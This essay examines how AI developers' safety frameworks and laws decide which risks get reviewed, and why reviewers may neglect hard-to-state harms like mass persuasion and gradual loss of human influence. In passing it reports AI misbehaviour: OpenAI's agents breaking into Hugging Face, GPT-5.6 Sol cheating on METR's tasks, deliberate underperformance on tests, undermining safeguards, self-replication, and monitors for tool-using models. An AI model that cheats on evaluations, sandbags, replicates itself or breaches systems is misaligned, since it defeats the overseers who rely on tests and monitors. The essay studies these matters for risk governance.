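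Even the narrower question can be hard to answer. To measure the risk from influence campaigns, Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training. This version scored within the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor in long conversations about tracking and surveillance. That finding is useful for judging the risk from stalkers, but a better refusal rate in one model would help only a little with the risk that cheap surveillance will strengthen governments against their citizens.

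The automation of AI research is closer to an exception. Besides testing what the model can do, Anthropic measures how much AI is speeding up work across the company, which is a way of studying how an organisation changes as it adopts AI. A similar study of a hospital or a ministry might record how many decisions staff still make themselves, or how often they overrule the system. But Anthropic's own research is easier for it to study, because it has the records and a strong reason to look at them.

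The absence of structural risks from the two academic studies is weaker evidence. The code of practice also covers how the setting in which people use a model can make a harm more likely, and many structural risks would belong there. Prandi and colleagues sorted questions only by the model's capabilities and propensities, so they would have had no category for a test of how institutions change. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on trust, inequality, work and the concentration of authority because they wanted to compare what developers can assess before anyone uses a model for a particular purpose.

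Developers have a similar excuse for the gap in their system cards. A card comes out on or near the day of release, when few people outside the company have used the model, and institutions may take years to change in response. But some earlier models have been in wide use for years, and developers could report the effects of those. Developers may also publish studies of wider effects elsewhere, which a count of system cards would miss.

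## How do written rules decide which risks are reviewed?

A developer's safety framework settles much of what reviewers will look at before they see a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, lists five conditions that a risk must meet before the company will measure it at every covered release. Two of them concern how well people can describe and test the danger, so the rules partly favour harms that are easy to state. Ease of statement doesn't explain every exclusion, though. OpenAI dropped mass persuasion from the framework in 2025, probably mainly because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm.

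### The first version

In December 2023, OpenAI adopted a framework that covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (OpenAI, 2023). Each category had four levels of risk, from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

OpenAI's risk levels for persuasion compared a model with human persuaders. Text as convincing as a low-quality article counted as low, and text as convincing as a typical op-ed as medium. A model at the high level would match a "country-wide change agent". At the critical level, it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Much of the worry was that a model could make strong persuasion nearly free, when it is usually rare because it takes a lot of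 human effort.

OpenAI described its list of risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream for "unknown unknowns". Staff would keep looking for new kinds of catastrophic risk, follow research and observed misuse, and decide whether the framework needed another category.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no workstream for unidentified dangers. OpenAI now reviews its main categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information", and its risk assessment draws on internal research, outside experts and governments. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this means revising the framework once a danger is known, whereas the old version allowed for dangers that nobody had identified yet. He had used the old version's category for unknown unknowns when he rated GPT-4 Turbo on a scale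 from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), giving it 2.2, more than any of the four named risks. It is hard to say what evidence would have changed that score to 1.5 or 3, so such a category can keep people looking for new dangers but can't easily settle whether to release a model.

### Three risks and five criteria

Under the 2025 version, OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

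- Plausible: people can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those perpetrators using the tools of about 2021.
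- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could put it right.

OpenAI took these partly from a framework by Meta. OpenAI explained that it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

There is a good case for requiring a measurement. Crossing a threshold can force OpenAI to delay a release or stop development, and executives under pressure could easily argue their way around a threshold that nobody can measure. But the company uses the same list to choose which dangers to measure at each release, so a risk without a good test may not get the work needed to develop one.

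The table applies the criteria to three risks. OpenAI has accepted the first as a Tracked Category. It has not published an assessment of persuasion against each criterion and has no category for gradual loss of influence, so the last two columns are based on the framework's wording.

| Criterion | Help with a known biological weapon | Mass persuasion | Gradual loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|
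| Plausible | Met | Probably met | Met only in outline, since no single capability drives it |
| Measurable | Met | Doubtful | Not met by tests of one model |
| Severe | Met | Probably not met, as OpenAI defines it | Doubtful, as OpenAI defines it |
| Net new | Met | Met, because of cost and scale | Probably met |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Met | Disputed | Met only at a late stage |

The weapon risk easily meets the criteria, mostly because of the danger itself. The "net new" criterion is useful here. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021, so it can't judge a new model harmless just because last year's model was already nearly as helpful.

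Persuasion fails OpenAI's criteria even though some of its effect can be measured. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. But OpenAI wants tests that closely track the severe harm, and a changed opinion in an experiment is very different from a changed election result.

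Severity is a firmer obstacle. A manipulated election could do enormous damage without killing thousands of people or causing a financial loss that anyone can calculate. When OpenAI explained why it had removed persuasion, it cited the framework's "specific definition of severe harms". A capability that misses some of the criteria can still enter a lower tier, called a Research Category, if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI removed persuasion from both tiers, which suggests that it did not see persuasion as a severe danger that merely lacked a good test.

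Gradual loss of human influence is hard to fit into the framework even before the criteria apply, because the framework tracks what models can do. Two models with identical scores could have very different effects, depending on who uses them and for what. A hospital, for example, may hand its decisions to a fairly mediocre system because it is cheap. The dollar threshold also fits this risk poorly, because people could lose their influence while the economy grows.

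The word "irremediable" in the fifth criterion describes this harm rather well, even though the criterion seems to rule out slow harms. But for years, reviewers at each launch could reasonably say that institutions can still take their decisions back. Once they no longer can, holding back another model would probably not help.

Two of OpenAI's other choices show that being easy to state is neither necessary nor sufficient for a harm to make the list. AI self-improvement is a Tracked Category even though OpenAI calls its possible consequences "hard-to-predict". The company accepted this vague harm because it could link it to a capability it can measure, using the speed of AI research. Few harms are easier to state than those of nuclear weapons, but OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks down to a Research Category in 2025. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting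 fissile material, and said it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting because much of the necessary knowledge is classified.

### What a Research Category gets

The 2025 version had five Research Categories. One covered nuclear and radiological threats, and the other four covered models acting for long periods without human direction, deliberately underperforming on tests, undermining safeguards, and surviving and copying themselves without human help.

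For each of these, OpenAI promises to develop its account of how harm could occur, work on better measurements and publish summaries where feasible. It reviews the research periodically, and the Safety Advisory Group considers whether the rules should change in response to the findings. The framework sets no timetable for this.

OpenAI's rules are weaker for Research Categories than for Tracked Categories. OpenAI doesn't commit to measuring Research Categories at every covered release, and they have no "High" or "Critical" thresholds. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI would have to halt development if a model reached a "Critical" threshold, until it had specified adequate protections. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", so the stronger rules apply to the dangers that are better understood.

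Some Research Categories have consequences, but mainly through the tracked ones. If a model that can act alone for long periods reaches the High level in cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI must also report on safeguards against misalignment. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI must find a way around that or assume a cautious upper bound on its abilities.

Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, is closer to what critics of the review process fear. OpenAI wrote that the threat models for autonomous replication and for long-range autonomy were "not yet sufficiently mature" for the scrutiny that a Tracked Category receives. It didn't say that the dangers were small. Mowshowitz thought this was clearly wrong, because RepliBench, a new benchmark of replication abilities released that same week, suggested that models were already close to being able to replicate.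 More generally, he argued that it is hopeless to defend only against moves one can "lay out in detail". OpenAI could answer that it was still studying the moves it hadn't yet laid out. That is true for autonomous replication, but OpenAI was no longer studying persuasion even in this way.

### The argument over persuasion

OpenAI also gave reasons other than its definition of severe harm. Its rules already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". As examples of its own contribution, it cited its support for state laws on labelling AI content and its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that works on recording where digital content comes from.

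The 2025 version kept part of the old category but dropped the effect on the public. In 2023 the category included tests for deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. The new version puts deception under the undermining of safeguards and social engineering under long-range autonomy.

Goldman and Kahn collected reactions from outside the company. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said it "ignores context", because persuasion can be far more dangerous to children or people under authoritarian governments. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a broader pattern of companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their models approach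 it.

Goldman and Kahn report that an anonymous AI safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI found the change reasonable. He said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He was openly arguing for testing a risk less because it is hard to state, though his view doesn't show why OpenAI made its decision.

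Mowshowitz concluded that, of the criteria, only "instantaneous or irremediable" could explain the removal. He granted that this criterion makes some sense, since companies have less need to prepare for a harm that people can deal with after it starts. But people may not want to undo what a model has persuaded them to do. A model at the old critical level might even convince its testers that it wasn't especially persuasive. He also thought it unrealistic to expect society to cope with such a model, even with advance warning.

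OpenAI has the better argument at the lower levels of persuasion. A propaganda campaign that relies on ChatGPT leaves traces in its accounts that investigators can find, and holding back one moderately persuasive model would hardly reduce the world's supply of propaganda. The argument is much weaker at the high and critical levels, which a framework for extreme dangers is meant to catch. OpenAI can't defend its position by pointing out that no model had reached those levels, because it wrote in the same document that its models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity either, and it tracked both.

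### The rewrite announced in 2026

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and GPT-6 Astra had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. The five criteria are newer, so a rewrite would not necessarily change them.

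OpenAI's announcement concerned the behaviour and security of its models. The company wants the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and deployment. It had already extended its automated monitoring of models that use tools, which it estimated to use about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI said nothing in the announcement about how it chooses which risks to track.

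As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its framework. On September 1, it was still using the existing one to classify Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers research, internal use and release. It has headings on containment, alignment tests, monitoring and misuse, but none on choosing which risks to review. If the new framework keeps to these subjects, it will offer more protection against a misbehaving model but will not change how persuasion and structural risks are treated.

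### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, has no checklist like OpenAI's. It names four developments that call for stronger protection:

- AI that helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons
- AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, which could sabotage them and make a later catastrophe more likely
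- AI that automates research in fields where fast progress could upset the global balance of power

Anthropic's item on research comes closer to a structural risk than anything in OpenAI's framework. Its example fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because this is "more tractable to assess". It adds that AI systems are probably strongest there, and that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. Anthropic thus acknowledges that ease of testing influenced its choice, but it also cites severity, and it is hard to say which counted for more.

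Anthropic has also kept a risk on its list after the measurements became unclear. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 rather than rely on those assessments alone. The current policy goes further by asking for strong arguments that a system is safe, without fixing in advance which tests must support them. This allows reviews to include risks that don't have a test score, but it also makes the rules easier to interpret loosely. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

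Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks to assess, but the policy doesn't specify what those criteria should be. In the first report under the new rules, Anthropic wrote that it focused on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". That list doesn't determine everything reviewers do, since it has no separate entry for cyberattacks or the model's welfare, and Anthropic's September system card covers both at length.

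Google DeepMind's policy is the best evidence that a safety framework can cover persuasion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Google DeepMind's was the only one to cover all four areas on their list: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also breaks down the risk of losing control of a model in more detail than most. But they found that it relies heavily on discretionary phrases, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", so a policy can include a risk without requiring the company to do very much about it.

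### What the law adds

OpenAI restored persuasion to its documents in May 2026, about a year after removing it. Its legal-compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, lists harmful manipulation along with cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, the same four risks named in the European Union's code of practice. This outcome wasn't certain. While the code was still in draft, some members of the European Parliament complained that tests for disinformation were becoming voluntary, according to Goldman and Kahn.

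The new entry on manipulation is less detailed than those for the other three risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three but not for manipulation. It also divides the other three into tiers of capability with examples, and gives manipulation a single paragraph, although it had written four levels for persuasion in 2023. The subject's novelty can't fully explain this, because most of the tiers for loss of control are "exploratory" too. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release probably explains some of the difference. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework*, which still omits persuasion, "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

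OpenAI uses "loss of control" for cases in which people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This doesn't cover the gradual loss of human influence. For example, a ministry might be able to switch off its AI systems but have nobody left who knows how to do the work.

The European code also requires developers to look for risks beyond the four it names, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A developer that took this duty seriously would at least have to consider what happens when institutions hand over their decisions to AI. OpenAI reports that it has "structured processes" for identifying such risks, but the resulting list contains only the four. The published document is a summary, so OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them.

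California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk than the *Preparedness Framework*, but its definition is narrower because the harm must come from one incident. OpenAI summarises the threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses "arising from a single incident". The slow transfer of decisions to AI in thousands of offices would not count, however large the total damage. An influence campaign would usually not count either, unless it set off something like a deadly riot. OpenAI's own legal definition is somewhat wider, because it gives the California threshold as one example of a severe harm.

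Anthropic deals with the statutory thresholds in documents separate from its main policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A gradual loss of human influence could fit that description without any single incident, but it isn't one of the policy's four thresholds. A broad definition of catastrophe therefore doesn't by itself ensure that a structural risk is reviewed.

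### Twelve companies' commitments

Other companies' frameworks also have a gap for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues, from SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Nine of the companies covered between two and four areas of risk, and most didn't explain why they chose those areas and left out others.

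No company scored above 10% on finding new kinds of risk, and almost all scored zero. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might turn up something new, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a process for discovering risks outside its existing list. This weakness will be harder to fix than most of the others, because there is hardly any good practice to copy. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, but would still score poorly on unknown risks.

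Cohere's framework has the clearest statement that a risk was left out because it was hard to study. The company excludes radiological and nuclear risks, along with AI systems that act or replicate on their own, because research on them is immature, "often lacking clear theoretical threat models or developed empirical methods". That may be a sensible choice for a smaller developer with few reviewers. But a company that followed this as a general rule would choose which risks to examine by how mature the research is, regardless of how bad the harm would be.

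The scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they write down. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave credit for this only if the practice appeared in the company's framework, because the earlier work might have been a one-off. They also assessed Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company rewrote it. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results. The scoring also involves judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, write its framework. None of this is likely to explain near-zero scores at all 12 companies, but the scores don't measure how much time anyone spends looking for new dangers.

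The law may give companies a reason to leave promises to search for unknown risks out of their frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company can easily keep a promise to run a particular biology test before each release, and easily prove that it did. Promising to search for unknown risks is riskier for the company, because after a disaster that nobody foresaw, it would have to show that it had searched hard enough.

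## Why would reviewers drift toward harms that are easy to state?

A review committee could neglect hard-to-state risks even if all its members thought those risks important. Research in psychology, economics and political science suggests four ways this could happen. People forget causes that are missing from a list. They give little weight to information they can't judge without a comparison. They work on whatever earns them credit. And some problems never get onto an agenda, so nobody has to decide anything about them.

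The evidence for these four explanations comes from students judging why a car won't start or what a second-hand dictionary is worth, from how firms pay their sales staff, and from local and national politics. Applying it to AI review is an inference, but a company or an outside evaluator could check each explanation's predictions.

### Gaps in the list

Reviewers normally start from a list of risks, such as OpenAI's three Tracked Categories. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein published an experiment in 1978 on how people treat an incomplete list, and they describe it in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

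The three psychologists used a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use these trees to estimate risks at nuclear plants. In this study the failure was a car that wouldn't start, and students estimated how many of every 100 such failures came from each cause. One group saw six causes and a box for "all other problems". Two other groups saw the same box but only three of the causes. In the instructions, the psychologists warned every group that the list of causes was probably incomplete.

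| Cause | Full list (93 students) | Short list A (29 students) | Short list B (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Not listed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Not listed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Not listed |
| Ignition | 14.4% | Not listed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Not listed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Not listed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
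| Correct share for "other", judging by the full list | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students with the full list blamed the starting system, the ignition or mischief for 39% of delays. List A left out those causes, so students who saw it should have added the 39 points to "all other problems". They added only about six and spread the rest over the battery, fuel and engine. In a follow-up study, people with a shortened list also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start.

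The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Those with list A gave "other" 21.5%, but the answers of mechanics with the full list implied it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students with the same list moved only 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics in total, so neither reading is very certain.

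Later researchers mostly accepted the result and argued about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that aren't in front of them. They may be unsure what a heading covers and, for example, count a faulty ignition as a battery problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results supported the first two explanations but not the third. Trust might matter more in a company, though, where the list comes from an official policy rather than a stranger running an experiment.

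Five studies in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* point to another cause. People seem to start by assigning equal probability to every category listed, then adjust too little for what they know. With four categories, "all other problems" starts at 25%, however many problems it covers. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. Similarly, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust completely for the missing causes.

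AI reviewers are specialists, so they would probably do better than the students, but they should still make the same kind of mistake. A company could test this in an afternoon by asking some of its reviewers to divide 100 hours among biology, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and "everything else". Other reviewers would get a longer list that also names persuasion, self-replication and the gradual loss of human influence. If the explanation is right, the reviewers with the short list should give fewer hours to "everything else" than the others give to the extra items and "everything else" combined. They should also judge the model safer overall. If the two groups gave about the same number of hours to risks outside the three main categories, that would count against the explanation.

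If reviewers start by dividing their time equally among the items on a list, adding an item will increase the hours spent on it, whether or not the extra time is warranted. Splitting cybersecurity into five items would likewise increase the hours spent on cybersecurity. The experiment would therefore show that the list influences reviewers, but not which list is best.

The fault-tree result also applies to anything missing from a list, including harms that are easy to state. An ignition fault is as easy to describe as a flat battery. Leaving risks off a list pushes reviewers toward easy-to-state harms only if hard-to-state risks are left off more often. Hard-to-state risks probably are left off more often in AI review, because OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before it becomes a Tracked Category.

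Slovic and colleagues also collected cases in which experts had overlooked a path to disaster, and some of these look like structural risks. People had long counted mining accidents among the harms of coal power, but were slow to discover what acid rain was doing to ecosystems. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly losses rose. Tests of the levees themselves could not have detected this change in behaviour. These anecdotes don't show how often experts miss slow harms compared with sudden ones.

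The same paper also gives a counterexample, a risk that nobody could measure but that was easy to picture. In the 1970s, leading recombinant DNA researchers publicly raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape and cause harm. They soon regretted it, because the scariest scenarios got the widest publicity and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. A vivid story may therefore draw as much public attention to a risk as a test score does.

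### Findings that are hard to judge alone

Reviewers can list a risk and still give it little weight if they can't tell whether a finding about it is good or bad. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students to imagine they were music students shopping for a second-hand dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those shown the smaller, intact dictionary offered more on average, about $24 compared with $20.

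Hsee argues that most people don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When people judge one dictionary by itself, they rely on the cover. When they see two, they can judge the number of entries by comparing them.

The difference between the groups of students who saw only one dictionary was weak (p = .1), but Hsee's later experiments gave clearer results. In one, 112 students set a salary for a programmer. One candidate had excellent grades and had written ten programs in the relevant computer language, while the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. Students had a much clearer idea of what the grades meant than the number of programs. When they judged each candidate alone, they offered substantially more to the one with better grades, but when they saw both, they leaned toward the more experienced one.

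Hsee's experiment with CD players bears most directly on AI review. One player had less distortion than the other (0.003% compared with 0.01%) but held five discs instead of 20. Students who judged one player at a time offered more for the 20-disc player. Hsee then told another set of students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students offered more for the player with the better sound, whether they judged the players separately or together. The products were the same, so the change came from telling students the range.

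A structural risk can remain hard to judge even after researchers have put a number on it. OpenAI can compare a model's score on its virology test with how well human virologists did. But suppose a study of hospitals shows that doctors overruled an AI system in 3% of cases. A reviewer can't tell from that figure whether the system is nearly always right or the doctors have stopped checking. The study will probably have little influence on the review until somebody finds out how often doctors overruled the system when it was new, or how often they overrule a human colleague.

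Hsee's work also suggests that examining a difficult risk can make a review look worse. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. By analogy, a safety report with 24 conclusive tests may look better to its readers than one with 31 conclusive tests and a few inconclusive studies of people's dependence on AI, although the longer report contains more information. A reviewer who expects this reaction has a reason to leave out the inconclusive studies.

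Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) later reviewed many studies and found that people's judgements differ systematically depending on whether they evaluate one option or several. Hsee's students could compare two dictionaries by their number of entries, but a review committee has no common unit for comparing a virology score with a survey of hospitals. Putting the two in adjacent columns won't show which is more worrying.

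An older study that Hsee discusses is closer to the committee's problem. Irwin and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay for cleaner air in Denver and for a better video recorder. People favoured cleaner air when they considered both together, and the video recorder when they considered one at a time. Hsee doubted that his own hypothesis explained this, because the options were so different. He suggested that people may find it hard to justify choosing the video recorder when they compare it directly with cleaner air. A committee member might similarly find it awkward to defend another week on a biology test that has become too easy if the next item on the page is a catastrophic risk that nobody has studied.

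A committee may have ten proposals to compare, and longer lists may weaken or change the effect. In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations* (2017), adding a third option changed the reversal.

If reviewers neglect hard-to-judge risks mainly because they struggle to compare them, they should spend more hours on those risks when they have a yardstick or consider several proposals together. If a company supplied both and reviewers still divided their hours the same way, poor comparison would not be the main reason for the neglect. The reviewers might have understood the risks all along and had other reasons for neglecting them.

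### Credit for documented findings

Reviewers may also understand a risk well but gain nothing by working on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their first example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

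An AI reviewer can take the teacher's place. Let *m* be the hours the reviewer spends on tests that produce documented findings, and *u* the hours spent looking for dangers that nobody has defined yet. The company can't tell how well the reviewer uses the second kind of hour, so it gives credit only for the first, at a rate *r*. Working *m* + *u* hours costs the reviewer *C*(*m* + *u*) in tiredness and lost free time. The reviewer chooses *m* and *u* to make the following as large as possible:

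*r* × *m* − *C*(*m* + *u*)

*C*′ is the cost to the reviewer of working one more hour. That hour is worth *r* − *C*′ to the reviewer if spent on documented tests and −*C*′ if spent on exploration. The difference is *r*, however the reviewer has divided the time so far. If *r* is greater than zero, the reviewer gains by moving every hour of exploration to documented tests, so *u* falls to zero. If *r* is zero, the reviewer doesn't mind how the hours are divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like their work up to a point, so a reviewer on a fixed salary will still put in some hours and will divide them as the company asks.

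Few reviewers are this indifferent to danger, so the model is more realistic if they also get some personal satisfaction from exploration, *v*(*u*), which grows more slowly with each extra hour. If they do both kinds of work, they will explore until one more hour of it brings as much satisfaction as an hour of testing brings credit, so *v*′(*u*) = *r*. Raising the credit for documented findings then reduces exploration without ending it. Even a company that employed only people who care deeply about unknown risks could get less work on those risks than its reviewers think wise.

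The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that make each other easier, where rewarding the measured task can increase work on the other. Some AI testing works this way. While trying to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, METR also learned a good deal about how the model cheats.

Exploration can also produce findings that people can document. During their week with Claude Opus 4.6, the US government's testers found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and they could show each one to the software's maintainers. Credit for findings therefore favours work that is likely to produce one before the deadline, which isn't necessarily work on known dangers. A search for software flaws often produces a finding in time, but a study of how ministries come to depend on AI seldom will.

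Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that an employer sometimes does best to pay a fixed wage and give no credit for the measured task. Their example is a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. The proof assumes that finishing on time is worthless if the builder gives no attention to the rest. AI review doesn't fit that assumption, because testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is valuable even if nobody explores anything else. Abolishing credit for such tests could easily do more harm than good.

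They also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first worker. For an AI company, this would mean separating the people who run scored tests from the people who look for new dangers.

The paper is mostly theory, but it cites research by Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when they had trouble measuring each person's sales. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit reward for sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a bonus would tempt those managers to neglect the long-term value of a business they don't own. These patterns fit the model, but they show how firms set pay, and only indirectly how workers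 spend their time.

If a regulator or a public ranking starts to give AI companies more credit for documented tests, the model predicts that reviewers will spend fewer hours on open-ended work, unless the new tests help with that work or the company hires more people. If open-ended work held steady or grew with the same staff and no such help, that would count against the explanation. To check this, researchers would need records of reviewers' hours before and after the change, and information about what earns reviewers a promotion. Some commercial pressure exists, since one person told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often need a business or legal reason. But that person was describing companies' decisions, and reviewers inside them may have other motives.

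### Problems that never reach the agenda

In the discussion so far, someone has already presented the committee with a choice. Political scientists use the term agenda-setting for the earlier process by which some issues reach decision-makers and others don't.

*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argues that people exercise power when they keep a disagreement from coming up for decision, as well as when they win a decision. The paper was objecting to the way political scientists studied who runs American towns. They looked at who won when officials made important decisions, and kept finding that many groups shared power, while sociologists kept finding that a small elite held it. Bachrach and Baratz describe a professor who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting, but sits there in silence when the moment comes. He may fear that he will seem disloyal, that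 nobody will support him, or that the institution will bury his proposal.

Suppose an AI review committee meets nine days before a launch to discuss three test scores. One member worries that hospitals are handing too many decisions to the company's models. To raise this, she would have to interrupt the discussion, and somebody would ask what she wants to do about it before the launch. She has no answer, so she says nothing. The minutes record that the committee agreed on every item, and an outsider who reads them will conclude that nobody was worried about hospitals.

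Bachrach and Baratz's idea is difficult to test because issues that nobody raises leave no record. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that they had never made it into a useful tool for analysis. He also thought they confused cases where somebody secretly keeps an issue off the agenda with cases where an institution's ordinary rules and habits favour other issues without anyone intending it. The distinction matters for AI companies. A chair who strikes out an awkward item is abusing their position, but a form with boxes only for test scores may have the same effect even though everyone involved acts in good faith.

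Researchers could partly avoid this difficulty by asking each committee member privately, before a meeting, which risks worry them most. If the agenda closely matched the private answers, Bachrach and Baratz's explanation would look wrong for that committee. If members often named risks that never reached the agenda, researchers would then need to find out whether somebody had removed those risks or nobody had proposed them.

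For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington to learn how issues get onto the agenda. He concluded that problems, proposed solutions and political circumstances develop largely separately. An issue advances when somebody joins them during a brief period of opportunity, which he called a policy window. Supporters of a solution often wait years for a suitable problem.

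The imaginary committee will therefore make progress on the worry about hospitals when somebody attaches a proposal to it. A colleague might suggest that the company ask hospital customers for a yearly count of how often doctors overrule the model. The danger hasn't changed and nobody understands it much better, but the committee now has something it can approve or reject after 20 minutes of discussion. Kingdon's account also implies that a team that has built a clever monitoring tool may persuade the committee to worry about whatever the tool happens to detect.

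Kingdon's theory would explain little about AI review if risks without a remedy reached the agenda as often as equally severe risks with one. Anthropic's long chapter on the welfare of its models is a partial counterexample, because what a company should do for a model is very unclear. But a chapter in a public report doesn't show that the topic got time in the meeting where people decide on a release.

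In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that governments can deal with only a few issues at once, so they ignore most signs of trouble until the pressure becomes too great, and then react suddenly. They found traces of this in the US federal budget. Spending on most programmes changes little from year to year, but a few have enormous jumps or cuts, far more often than a bell curve would predict.

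On this account, the worry about hospitals might be absent from eleven monthly agendas and take up most of the twelfth, after a newspaper reports a death, even though the evidence could have accumulated steadily all year. People respond similarly to natural hazards. Slovic and colleagues report that sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then decline as memories fade, and that managers on flood plains seem to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one. Review committees may likewise prepare for a repeat of the last incident and neglect worse versions of it.

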